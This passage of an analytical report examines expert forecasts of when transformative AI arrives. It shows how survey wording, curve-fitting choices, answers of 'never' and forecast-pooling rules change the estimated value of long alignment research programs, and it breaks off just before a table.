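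Answers to another question in the same survey suggest that many panelists expect enormous effects before AGI in this strict sense. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans. The total is 35%, compared with about 20% for AGI by 2039. Such effects are arguably closer to TAI than the panel's AGI is. If they set the deadline, a program due in 2040 would have about a 65% chance of finishing in time rather than 80%, although the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians.

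The panel's forecasts may also be too late. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. On May 8, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is a reason to shift the early part of the panel's forecast toward sooner dates. It is weaker evidence about arrival after 2050, which depends more on whether progress stalls than on how fast it is now.

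### An older survey with widely scattered late dates

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked respondents directly for a late percentile, the year by which they saw a 90% chance that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist. They also asked for the 10% and 50% years. They defined the milestone as machine intelligence able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In 2012 and 2013 they surveyed attendees of two groups of AI conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of 549 people, 170 replied.

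| Chance that it exists | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 59 years | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years | 4.1% |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 396 years | 16.5% |

Respondents disagreed most, in years, about the 90% date. A few extreme answers could account for much of the 396-year standard deviation. Respondents could choose dates as late as the year 5000, and one person choosing that year would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 240 years. The four groups' medians are less sensitive to such answers, but they also spread out for later dates. They range from 2020 to 2024 for the 10% date, from 2040 to 2050 for the 50% date and from 2065 to 2093 for the 90% date.

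The standard deviation at all three points was between two and three times the average wait from 2013, so the disagreement stayed about the same relative to the length of the wait. Respondents may therefore have disagreed mainly about the overall pace of progress, which produces a gap in years that widens as the dates get later. The wider gap still matters to anyone planning a research program, because the program's length is also measured in years.

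Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. For the 90% date, 28 people answered "never", presumably because they thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would never exist. If the 2075 median also excludes these people, counting their answers as later than any date would move the median to the 60th percentile of the dates the others gave, which is probably well after 2075. The same correction would hardly change the median for the 50% date, because only seven people answered "never" for it.

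Their paper also publishes answers from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Of 123 participants, 50 said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said they never would. In a survey about seven years later, the median respondent was 90% confident that an easier milestone would be reached by 2075. The 2006 figures are shares of people rather than probabilities, but the contrast still shows how much the late part of an expert forecast can depend on who is asked and what they are asked.

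### From stated forecasts to survival probabilities

A planner who estimates S(t) from these sources has to account for differences in which milestone each forecast uses, what it assumes and how it treats "never".

Alignment research has to be ready before AI becomes dangerous, and none of the milestones marks exactly when that happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes between AI having a capability, organizations deploying it and society being transformed by it. The deadline for alignment is probably closest to capability, since a misaligned system could do great harm before many businesses had bought it. The expert panel counts AGI as having arrived only once it is on sale at a reasonable price and most of the panel recognizes it, so the panel's 60% may overstate the chance that a research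 program due in 2050 finishes in time. The Automated Coder could arrive well before dangerous AI, so forecasts of it may understate that chance. Definitions can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the automation of all jobs.

Near the median, a planner can convert a forecast for one milestone into a forecast for another by adding a few years. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's medians for the Automated Coder and expert-level AI were about one year apart, and Lifland's were two and a half years apart. In the tail, the gap depends on whether progress stalls between the milestones, which forecasters largely decide by judgment. In each of his simulations, Halstead capped the gap at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, choosing among these four options at random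 with equal probability. In three-quarters of the simulations, expert-level AI therefore arrives within ten years of the Automated Coder, or only slightly later, even if the model would otherwise have produced a longer gap. Müller and Bostrom's median respondent allowed for a longer gap, giving a 25% chance that superintelligence would arrive more than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. Among the most-cited authors, the median was 50%.

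Some forecasts also exclude certain causes of delay. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the project's forecasters had not thought much about this before. Their supplementary materials implied an allowance for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Nesov, by contrast, includes a possible international pause in the 20% probability he gives to AGI arriving in 2045 or later.

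A planner can put the missing delays back. Let q be the chance that a pause, a war or regulation would hold TAI back beyond a program's completion date, whatever was technically feasible. If q is independent of the technical difficulty,

S(actual) = S(feasible) + (1 − S(feasible)) × q.

Suppose Kokotajlo's 6% probability of no AGI by 2050 assumed the fastest feasible progress. A 10% chance of a pause lasting until then would raise that probability to about 15%, which would more than double the value of a 25-year program. If the starting figure were 60%, the same chance of a pause would raise it only to 64%. Whether a forecast allows for a pause therefore matters most when it gives late AGI a low probability.

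Müller and Bostrom's respondents assumed that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". This excludes fewer scenarios than the AI Futures Project does. A planner shouldn't simply add the excluded scenarios back, because although a pause in AI development could leave alignment researchers free to work, a general collapse of science would probably stop them too.

Whether a forecast includes the chance of "never" matters far more for late dates than for early ones. The expert panel's conditional answers leave out the 20% chance that panelists will not agree on AGI this century. Used directly as survival probabilities, those answers give 0.75 in 2039, 0.50 in 2050 and 0.25 in 2065. Including the 20% raises these values to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. Leaving it out therefore lowers the value of a program due in 2039 by about 6% and the value of one due in 2065 by almost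 40%. For a program due in 2100, it would lower the survival probability from 0.20 to zero.

The table gives S at about 10, 25 and 40 years after the date of each forecast, using the nearest stated date within three years. A dash means the source gives no such figure in words. Bracketed ranges show the limits set by the percentiles on either side.

| Forecast | Milestone | 10 years | 25 years | 40 years |
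|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI matching top experts | 0.24 | 0.06, or just over 0.10 on Ord's reading | – |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, January 2026 (second-hand) | Superintelligence | – (at least 0.10) | – (at least 0.10) | – (at least 0.10) |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | – (0.10 to 0.50) | – (0.10 to 0.50) | – (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | 0.20 | – (at most 0.20) | – (at most 0.20) |
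| Ord, 2026 | TAI | 0.50 | – (0.10 to 0.50) | – (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AGI, as agreed by the panel | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines able to do most jobs | 0.90 | 0.50 | – (0.10 to 0.50) |

The figures missing from published forecasts are mostly for late arrival dates, which are the ones needed to estimate the value of slow research programs. Epoch AI found the same gaps when it compared published timelines, and it interpolated between the points that forecasters had given. It also warned that the forecasts were for slightly different events.

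At 25 years, the stated values for current forecasts range from 0.06 to 0.60, so a program worth 100 units if it succeeds could be worth from 6 to 60 units. Part of that tenfold range exists because the forecasts use different milestones. At 40 years, only the expert panel provides a figure. A planner who adopted Ord's forecast could value a 40-year program at 11 units or 49 without contradicting any percentile Ord has stated.

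## How a fitted curve fills in the tail

Planners often fill gaps like these by assuming a smooth curve. They choose a family of curves, find the member that passes through the forecaster's stated points, and read off S(t) at the date they need. This is fairly safe between two stated points, but beyond the last one the answer depends mostly on the family they chose.

### Three curves through two answers

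Suppose a forecaster gives TAI a 25% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 50% chance within 10, and says nothing more. Strictly, S(40) could then be anything from 0 to 0.50. Statisticians who study waiting times often use the Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic families. Each has two adjustable numbers, so each can match both answers exactly:

- Weibull: S(t) = 0.5^((t/10)^1.27)
- Lognormal: S(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/10) ÷ 1.03)
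- Log-logistic: S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/10)^1.58)

The log-logistic is the easiest curve to calculate by hand. The odds that TAI has arrived are 1 to 3 at year 5 and even at year 10, so they triple each time the number of years doubles. They reach 3 to 1 at year 20 and 9 to 1 at year 40, which makes S(40) one in ten. The figures in the table are this report's own calculations, and the last two columns give the yearly hazard.

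| Curve | S(3) | S(7) | S(20) | S(40) | S(60) | Hazard at year 10 | Hazard at year 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 8.5% | 12% |
| Lognormal | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.089 | 0.041 | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Log-logistic | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.055 | 7.5% | 3.5% |

The three curves stay within about three percentage points of each other over the first ten years, so asking more questions about the next decade would hardly help to choose between them. But a 40-year program worth 100 units if it finished in time has an expected value of 1.8 units on the Weibull curve, 8.9 on the lognormal and 10 on the log-logistic.

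The curves diverge because their families make different assumptions about the hazard. The forecaster's answers imply that it rises at first: a quarter of the probability arrives in the first five years, and a third of what remains arrives in the next five. A rising hazard keeps rising indefinitely on the Weibull curve, but peaks and then declines on the other two. A slowdown in compute growth would be a reason to expect a decline, but the two answers contain no information about such a slowdown.

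If the forecaster adds a 20% chance that TAI never arrives, S(40) can't fall below 0.20. Refitting the three families with the original 25% and 50% unchanged, and the other 80% spread over possible arrival dates, gives S(40) of 0.201, 0.221 and 0.234. The program is then worth 20 to 23 units whichever family is used. The answer about "never" affects the estimate more than the choice of family did. A figure of 20% is not unusual, since the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave the same chance of no agreed AGI this century.

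Planners also need to know whether the forecaster assumed, in the first two answers, that TAI arrives eventually. If so, the overall chances are 20% within 5 years and 40% within 10, and S(40) lies between 0.21 and 0.28.

### What the AI Impacts surveys asked

The best-known forecasts of this kind come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers four times. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, in which 352 of 1,634 researchers replied. The second, in 2022, had 738 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which drew 2,778 respondents in October 2023, about 15% of those who could be reached. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

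The surveys cover two very similar milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (Müller and Bostrom used the same name for a much easier milestone.) "Full automation of labor" means that, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions include an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption.

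AI Impacts also splits respondents at random between two forms of question. Half estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimate the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, or within 10, 20 and 40 years for the every-task milestone. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier round, and AI Impacts kept it so that the rounds would stay comparable.

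Each respondent therefore supplies three points. The analysts fit a gamma curve to them, which is another family with two adjustable numbers. They choose the curve that minimizes

L = (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²,

where the p's are the respondent's probabilities and the q's are the curve's probabilities at the same dates. They then average everyone's curves, date by date. For 2023 this gave a 10% chance of machines that can do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For every occupation, the dates were 2037 and 2116.

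### Where the gamma curve misses

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points, but usually not three. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares the 2023 answers with the curves fitted to them. The typical fit was acceptable, but more than 15% of fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve matched the 50% answer and one other exactly but missed the third, which was either the 10% or the 90% answer.

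One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years of the survey, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fit therefore cut the chance of later arrival from one in ten to one in 5,000. The formula for L allows this because it counts a ten-point miss near 90% no more heavily than one near 50%, although the miss near 90% can remove nearly all the probability of later arrival. Adamczewski recommends a different penalty, the log loss, which avoids the most extreme misses.

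The treatment of "never" has a similar effect. When someone typed "never" or "infinity", Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years. A respondent might give 10% within 20 years and 50% within 50, then type "never" for the 90% date. Any ordinary gamma curve reaches 100% long before year 100,000,000, so it misses the third answer by ten points whatever its shape, and that answer has no influence on the fit. The best fit matches the first two answers and, by this report's own calculation, puts the chance of arrival after 200 years at about 0.2%, although the respondent had put it at more than 10%.

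At most about 1% of respondents can have typed "never" for the 90% date of either milestone, because more such answers would have pushed the averages above those Adamczewski reports. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, which put a "never" box beside the list of years, 16.5% ticked it. The respondents and milestones differ, so the box can't explain the whole difference, but people may well be more willing to tick "never" than to type it into a field that asks for a number.

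These misfits have little effect on the survey's overall result. Adamczewski tried Weibull curves, generalized gamma curves and flexible curves of his own design that pass through all three points, and the averaged forecast barely changed. He had no obvious motive to find so little difference, since he offers the flexible curves through a forecasting tool he built.

Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, except that most of the fits were adequate. Averaging partly explains it. If 15% of respondents each lost ten percentage points of tail, the average would drop by only 1.5 points. The average also gets most of its tail from people who think late arrival is likely, not from the last few points of people who expect early arrival. When he looked at the probabilities people gave for the automation of every occupation by 2080 or 2100, he found one large cluster near zero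 and another near one, so redrawing the end of each person's curve changes the average little.

This protection doesn't extend to a planner who uses one person's forecast, or to the survey's average beyond the dates respondents considered. Among respondents who gave probabilities for set years, the median answers about every occupation were 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. For someone who gave both answers, a Weibull curve through them reaches 50% after about 140 years, a log-logistic after about 165 and a lognormal after about 230. AI Impacts didn't ask this half of its respondents about any date more than 50 years away, but the averaged curve for every occupation extends for centuries, reaching 80% in 2843 in Adamczewski's reconstruction.

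### How the question changes the tail

Estimates for programs of up to 40 years don't require extrapolating these surveys, because half the respondents directly gave probabilities for suitable dates. The table converts their average 2023 answers into survival probabilities without using a fitted curve.

| Milestone | S(10) | S(20) | S(40) | S(50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.45 | not asked |
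| Every occupation | 0.94 | 0.88 | not asked | 0.75 |

Survival can't rise over time, so S(40) for every occupation must be at least 0.75. A 40-year program worth 100 units on success therefore has an expected value of at least 75 units if the planner takes the deadline from the question about every occupation, compared with 45 units if the planner uses the other question.

Logically, the occupations should come first or at the same time, because machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they offer several possibilities. Only the every-task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and one asking for a job likely to be among the last automated.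 Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have pictured physical work only when they read "occupations", or answered about adoption despite the instruction.

RAND's review of AGI forecasting gives the last explanation some support. It describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey's wording expressly excludes deployment. If Sarma and colleagues could make that mistake with the published definition available, respondents working through a long questionnaire could too. Any adoption delay included in the later answers would make slow programs look better than they are.

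The form of the question also matters. In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents either to name years for set probabilities or to give probabilities for set years. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, while the second group's put it 34 years away. Because the assignment was random, the form of the question is the likely cause of the difference. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues note the same pattern in the 2016 and 2022 rounds in the peer-reviewed version, published in 2025.

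The form of the question affects S(40) more than the choice of curve does. In the first group, the median answers were 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. A curve through those two points gives an S(40) of 0.18 with a Weibull, 0.17 with a lognormal and 0.16 with a log-logistic. These values are close because year 40 lies between the two points. In the second group, which was asked directly about 40 years, the median answer was 50%, or an S(40) of 0.50. The estimated value of a 40-year program therefore differs by a factor of about three between the two forms of the question.

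Adamczewski thinks the questions about tasks and occupations are two wordings of the same question and that the headline result should combine them. He gives them equal weight and switches from averaging the respondents' curves to taking their median, though he has very low confidence in that choice. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Under this forecast, a program due in 2048 has an 80% chance of being in time, compared with roughly 50% under the published every-task curve. For a program due in 2110, the combined forecast is slightly less favorable than the every-task one.

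Most readers see only the earlier date, the one for every task. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported the every-task date, the occupation date or both. Six gave only the every-task date, and the seventh gave both.

### How the dates have moved

The table shows the year in which the averaged forecast reaches 50%, with the number of years from the survey year in brackets. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the new survey round.

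| Survey year | Every task | Every occupation | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (45 years) | 2136 (120 years) | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (38 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 (24 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 (18 years) | 2098 (74 years) | 56 years |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT launched and both waits shrank by more than a third. Respondents revised their near dates far less than their distant ones. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved only one year earlier on average over the same period, and 11 of them moved later.

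The two ends of a forecast can also move separately, so a planner who follows only the early part can miss a large change in the later part. In 2016 the averaged forecast for every occupation gave a 10% chance by about 2036. In the 2023 forecast the 10% date was almost the same, 2037, but the 50% date was two decades earlier than before.

Changes in who answered probably don't explain the 2023 shift. AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two held much the same views as the rest. The fourth round needs more caution. About 10% of invited researchers replied, leaving 1,580 answers after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the organizers think researchers at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws names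 from. The answers also date from the end of 2024, before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and were more than 18 months old when they appeared.

### Extrapolations that time has tested

AI forecasters can't yet compare a fitted tail with what happened, but health economists sometimes can. A drug trial usually reports results while many of its patients are still alive, but a health service deciding whether to pay for the drug wants to know how long patients will live on average. Analysts therefore fit curves, often from the same three families, to the first few years of data and extend them over the patients' remaining lives.

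CheckMate 067, a trial in 945 people with advanced melanoma, ran long enough to test this. It compared two drugs that help the immune system attack tumors, ipilimumab and nivolumab, given alone and together. Wolchok and colleagues reported survival at two and three years in 2017, and at ten years in *Final, 10-Year Outcomes with Nivolumab plus Ipilimumab in Advanced Melanoma* (2025). The extrapolations below, calculated for this report, run a curve from each of the three families through the two- and three-year figures and extend it to year ten. This is a rough version of the method, because a real appraisal would use every patient's record.

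| Treatment | Alive at 2 years | Alive at 3 years | Extrapolated to 10 years | Alive at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipilimumab | 45% | 34% | 7–12% | 19% |
| Nivolumab | 59% | 52% | 29–32% | 37% |
| Both | 64% | 58% | 37–40% | 43% |

All nine extrapolations were too low. For the combination they missed by only three to six percentage points, but for ipilimumab alone the true figure was 1.6 to 2.7 times the extrapolated figure. Using the range across several curve families as the uncertainty would have excluded the true figure in every row.

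Two things probably pushed survival above the curves. In some patients these drugs control the cancer for good, so the death rate among survivors falls faster than the curves allow. Patients who started on ipilimumab alone could also go on to newer drugs, which lowered their later death rate, an effect the early data couldn't show. Health economists can deal with the first problem by fitting "cure" models, which assume that a share of patients will never die of the disease. The probability a forecaster gives to "never" plays the same role in a timeline forecast. One trial doesn't show that extrapolations are usually too low, though, and survival on drugs of this type is hard to extrapolate because some patients do so well for so long.

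The comparison with AI fails because a trial's survival curve summarizes hundreds of observed deaths, while a timeline curve summarizes a few opinions about an event that has never happened. Asking more people adds opinions but no observations of the event. Health economists can also check a tail against older trials, cancer registries and the death rates of the general population. AI forecasters have no comparable data, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

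Waiting won't help much either, because TAI arrives only once. In the example with two answers, the Weibull curve gives a 98% chance of arrival within 40 years and the log-logistic gives 90%. If TAI came in year 25, both forecasters could say they had expected it by then, and nobody would learn which tail was right.

### When an unknown tail governs the expected value

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the expected cost of a risk can depend almost entirely on the part of the distribution that the data can't determine.

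He argues that because nobody has many observations of extreme outcomes, the spread of possible outcomes is itself uncertain, and averaging over the possible spreads produces a fatter tail than any single middling estimate would. For example, a lognormal timeline forecast with a ten-year median and a σ of 1 has S(40) of 0.083 and S(160) of 0.003. If the forecaster instead gives even odds to a σ of 0.5 and a σ of 1.5, S(40) rises only slightly, to 0.090, but S(160) rises to 0.016, nearly six times its earlier value.

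Weitzman then combines the tail probabilities with a standard economic model, in which the harm from losing one more unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that harm grows faster than the probabilities shrink, each further stretch of the tail adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the total is infinite. An analyst can keep the total finite by capping the worst loss, but the result then depends heavily on the cap, which the data don't determine either.

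This applies only partly to a slow alignment program, because the program's payoff is capped at v. A finished method is worth the same whether TAI arrives one year after completion or a thousand, so the program's expected value can't exceed v, however fat the tail is. For the forecaster who gave only two probabilities, 25% within 5 years and 50% within 10, a 40-year program must be worth between nothing and half of v. That range is wide, but a planner can work with it, and no remote scenario can dominate the estimate.

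The cap would disappear for work that did a fixed amount of good in every year before TAI, for as long as that took. Its value would be proportional to the average wait,

value = b × ∫ S(t) dt,

where b is the good done per year. The average wait is about 12 years on the Weibull curve, 17 on the lognormal and 22 on the log-logistic. With any chance of "never" it is infinite, and the planner has to decide when the benefits would stop for some other reason. Weitzman's problem then returns in full. Few alignment programs look like this, since their purpose is to have something ready by a deadline.

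For a capped program, the tail still has a large effect on comparisons. Suppose the same forecaster is choosing between the 40-year program and a project that needs five years. All three curves pass through the stated answer for year 5, so S(5) is 0.75 in each case. For the 40-year program to be the better choice, its success must be worth at least 42 times as much as the five-year project's under the Weibull curve, 8.5 times under the lognormal and 7.5 times under the log-logistic. If the forecaster adds a 20% chance of "never", the requirement falls to between 3.2 and 3.7 times for all three curves.

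## Individual forecasts and pooled forecasts

A planner who consults several forecasters has to fill in the tail of each one's curve and also combine the curves, which statisticians call pooling. The choice of pooling rule hardly matters when the forecasters roughly agree, but it can change the estimated value of a slow research program severalfold when they fall into two camps.

### Four ways to combine two forecasts

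Suppose one forecaster has a median of 5 years for TAI and another has a median of 40, and both forecasts are lognormal with a spread σ of 0.7. A 30-year program worth 100 units if it finished in time is worth half a unit on the first forecast, where S(30) is 0.005, and 66 units on the second, where S(30) is 0.66. A planner who trusts both forecasters equally could combine them in at least four ways:

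- A linear pool averages their probabilities for each date. S(30) is (0.005 + 0.66) ÷ 2, or 0.33.
- Quantile averaging works on dates instead. The planner averages the two medians, then the two 90th percentiles, and so on for every probability. The result is a lognormal with a median of 22.5 years and the same σ, which gives an S(30) of 0.34.
- Averaging log-years also works on dates, but takes the square root of their product. The median is √(5 × 40), or 14.1 years, and S(30) is 0.14.
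- The geometric mean of odds turns each probability into odds and takes the square root of their product. The odds against arrival by year 30 are about 0.0053 to 1 for the first forecaster and 1.94 to 1 for the second. The combined odds are 0.10 to 1, so S(30) is 0.09.

The table gives the results at other dates. All of its figures are original arithmetic.

| | Median (years) | S(10) | S(20) | S(30) | S(50) |
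|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short forecaster | 5 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Long forecaster | 40 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Linear pool | 14.1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Average of years | 22.5 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Average of log-years | 14.1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 14.1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Three of the four rules produce the same median, but the 30-year program is worth 33 units under one of them and 9 under another. The linear pool and the average of years agree at year 30 only because their curves cross at about year 31. At year 50, the linear pool leaves 50% more probability in the tail than the average of years does.

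The rules also produce pooled forecasts with different shapes. Averaging dates keeps the shape that the two forecasts share but moves it between them, so most of the probability lands on dates that neither forecaster thinks especially likely. A linear pool keeps both forecasters' dates. Its density here has one peak at about year 3, followed by a long shoulder through the 20s and 30s. If both forecasters were more certain, with a σ of 0.5, the shoulder would become a second peak at about year 31, with a trough near year 15. A pooled forecast can therefore have two peaks when each individual forecast has only one. The two peaks reflect disagreement between the forecasters, even if none of them expects progress to stall and then resume.

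The linear pool has one clear advantage for valuing a slow program. Because the program's value is proportional to S(R), its value under the pool is exactly the average of its values under the members' forecasts. This is the right answer for a planner who thinks that one of the two forecasters is right but can't tell which. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case where one expert gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and the listener doesn't know whom to trust. The geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%, but the post recommends the plain average of 5.5%.

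But each forecaster may know something the other doesn't. One might understand chip supply and the other the history of research paradigms. The ideal forecast would then use both kinds of knowledge and could be narrower than either forecaster's own.

### Who supplies the late probability

In the two-person linear pool, the long forecaster supplies over 99% of the probability of arrival after year 30, so the pooled S(30) is almost exactly that forecaster's weight times 0.66. It is 0.17 with a weight of 0.25 and 0.07 with a weight of 0.1. The estimated value of the slow program therefore depends largely on whom planners invite to the panel and how much weight they give each member.

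The next table shows how each rule responds to three changes. In the second column, the short forecaster keeps a median of 5 years but is more certain (σ = 0.42), which cuts that forecaster's S(30) from 0.005 to about 0.00001. In the third column, the panel has nine short forecasters and one long one. The last column uses the original two forecasters, but the long one now gives a 20% chance that TAI never arrives and the short one gives a 0% chance.

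| Rule | S(30), original pair | S(30), short forecaster more certain | S(30), nine short and one long | Pooled chance of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 10% |
| Average of years | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 20% |
| Average of log-years | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.09 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0% |

Under the geometric mean of odds, one very confident member can nearly eliminate the tail. Changing the short forecaster's probability from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100,000 makes almost no difference to a linear pool, but it reduces the geometric mean by a factor of 20. Few people can tell those two probabilities apart by introspection, and a curve fitted to two or three answers could easily produce either.

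The last column shows the opposite problem with averaging dates. The average of any finite date and "never" is "never", so the pooled forecast includes the long forecaster's full 20% probability of "never". If the short forecaster gives "never" a probability of zero, pooling by the geometric mean of odds removes that 20% completely.

Some groups use the median member's probability for each date instead of an average. With six forecasters who have short timelines and five who have long ones, the median S(30) is 0.005. If one forecaster with a short timeline leaves and one with a long timeline joins, the median jumps to 0.66, while a linear pool moves only from 0.30 to 0.36. The median protects against a few strange answers, but it is unstable when a group is close to evenly split. The AI Impacts respondents were similarly split over whether every occupation would be automated by 2080 or 2100.

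Taylor and Meng describe another option, the trimmed pool, which leaves out some of the forecasts so that its designer can control how wide the result is. On the panel of ten, dropping the most extreme forecast at each end would remove the only long forecaster and cut S(30) from 0.07 to 0.005, even though it treats both ends alike.

### Which rule is better calibrated

A forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as it implies. For example, one event in ten comes later than the forecast's 90th percentile. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) proves that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide if the forecasts sometimes differ.

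For each past event, the proof takes the probability that the forecast had given to the event arriving by the date it actually came. If the forecast is calibrated, these probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a linear pool, the probability for each event is the average of the members' probabilities, and these averages bunch towards the middle unless the members always agree. Too few events then fall in the pool's early and late tails, so the pool gave those tails too much probability.

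Suppose the logarithm of the waiting time depends on three equally important influences. One calibrated forecaster knows the first, another knows the second, and nobody knows the third. A linear pool averages the two forecasters' probabilities. The event comes later than the pool's 90th percentile only about 5% of the time (original calculation), although the pool gives this a 10% chance.

Experts are often overconfident, though, and then the extra width helps. If both forecasters in the example gave a spread half as large as it should be, the event would come after each one's 90th percentile about 26% of the time, and after the linear pool's 90th percentile about 17% of the time. The pool would still be too narrow, but less so than either individual forecast. Gneiting and Ranjan give this as a reason why linear pools have done well in practice.

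Tests on real forecasts give mixed results for averaging dates (quantile averaging). *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that quantile averaging gives the same mean as a linear pool but always a smaller variance. For the forecasters with medians of 5 and 40 years, both methods give a mean of about 29 years, but the standard deviation is 23 years with quantile averaging and 37 with the linear pool. The paper also compares the two methods on GDP growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a regular survey of economists. Quantile averaging did better both when the linear pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

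In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) found a much less favourable result for quantile averaging in 49 studies of expert judgement. It gave the most informative forecasts of the three methods he compared, but it worsened statistical accuracy. A standard test at the 5% level rejected the hypothesis that its forecasts were accurate in 28 of the 49 studies, when chance alone would produce two or three rejections. Narrowing a group's forecast is dangerous when its members are already overconfident, but that can't fully explain why the economic data gave a different result, because there quantile averaging did better than the linear pool even when the pool was overconfident.

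The closest test to the AI problem concerns waiting times. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) sought to predict when the first hard freeze of autumn would reach places in Norway and nearby countries. They turned two kinds of weather forecast, one issued a month before the other, into survival curves, often lognormals. To compare pooling rules, they simulated a similar problem in which each source contained information that the other lacked. The two sources were equally good in some simulations, and one was much better in others.

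Besides the linear pool, they tried more flexible rules that can also correct the pool's bias and width. Each rule has three settings that must be fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. With 1,000 past years of data, the flexible rules clearly beat the linear pool when the sources were equally good, but only slightly when one was better. With 20 past years, two of the flexible rules produced forecasts that were too narrow, and when one source was much better than the other, every combination did worse than the better source alone.

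The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes several other corrections of this kind, including one that adjusts the spread of each member's forecast before pooling. Planners can't fit any of them to AI timelines, because they have no past arrivals of TAI to learn from. They also can't tell whether the forecasters are calibrated or overconfident, so they don't know whether a linear pool makes the tail too fat or leaves it too thin. The simulations also included a source biased towards early dates. The linear pool kept part of that bias, and if every source had shared it, averaging could not have removed it.

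### Three forecasters who disagreed in 2023

Kokotajlo, Erdil and Cotra compared their forecasts in *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Their median forecasts for AI that could do 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil. In his Forethought essay, Ord observes that the three curves have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a good deal despite their different medians. He thinks one "could do a lot worse" than to use a mixture of the three, which is a linear pool.

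The table gives estimates of what such a pool would imply, assuming each forecast is lognormal with the stated median and a σ of 1. Years are counted from 2023.

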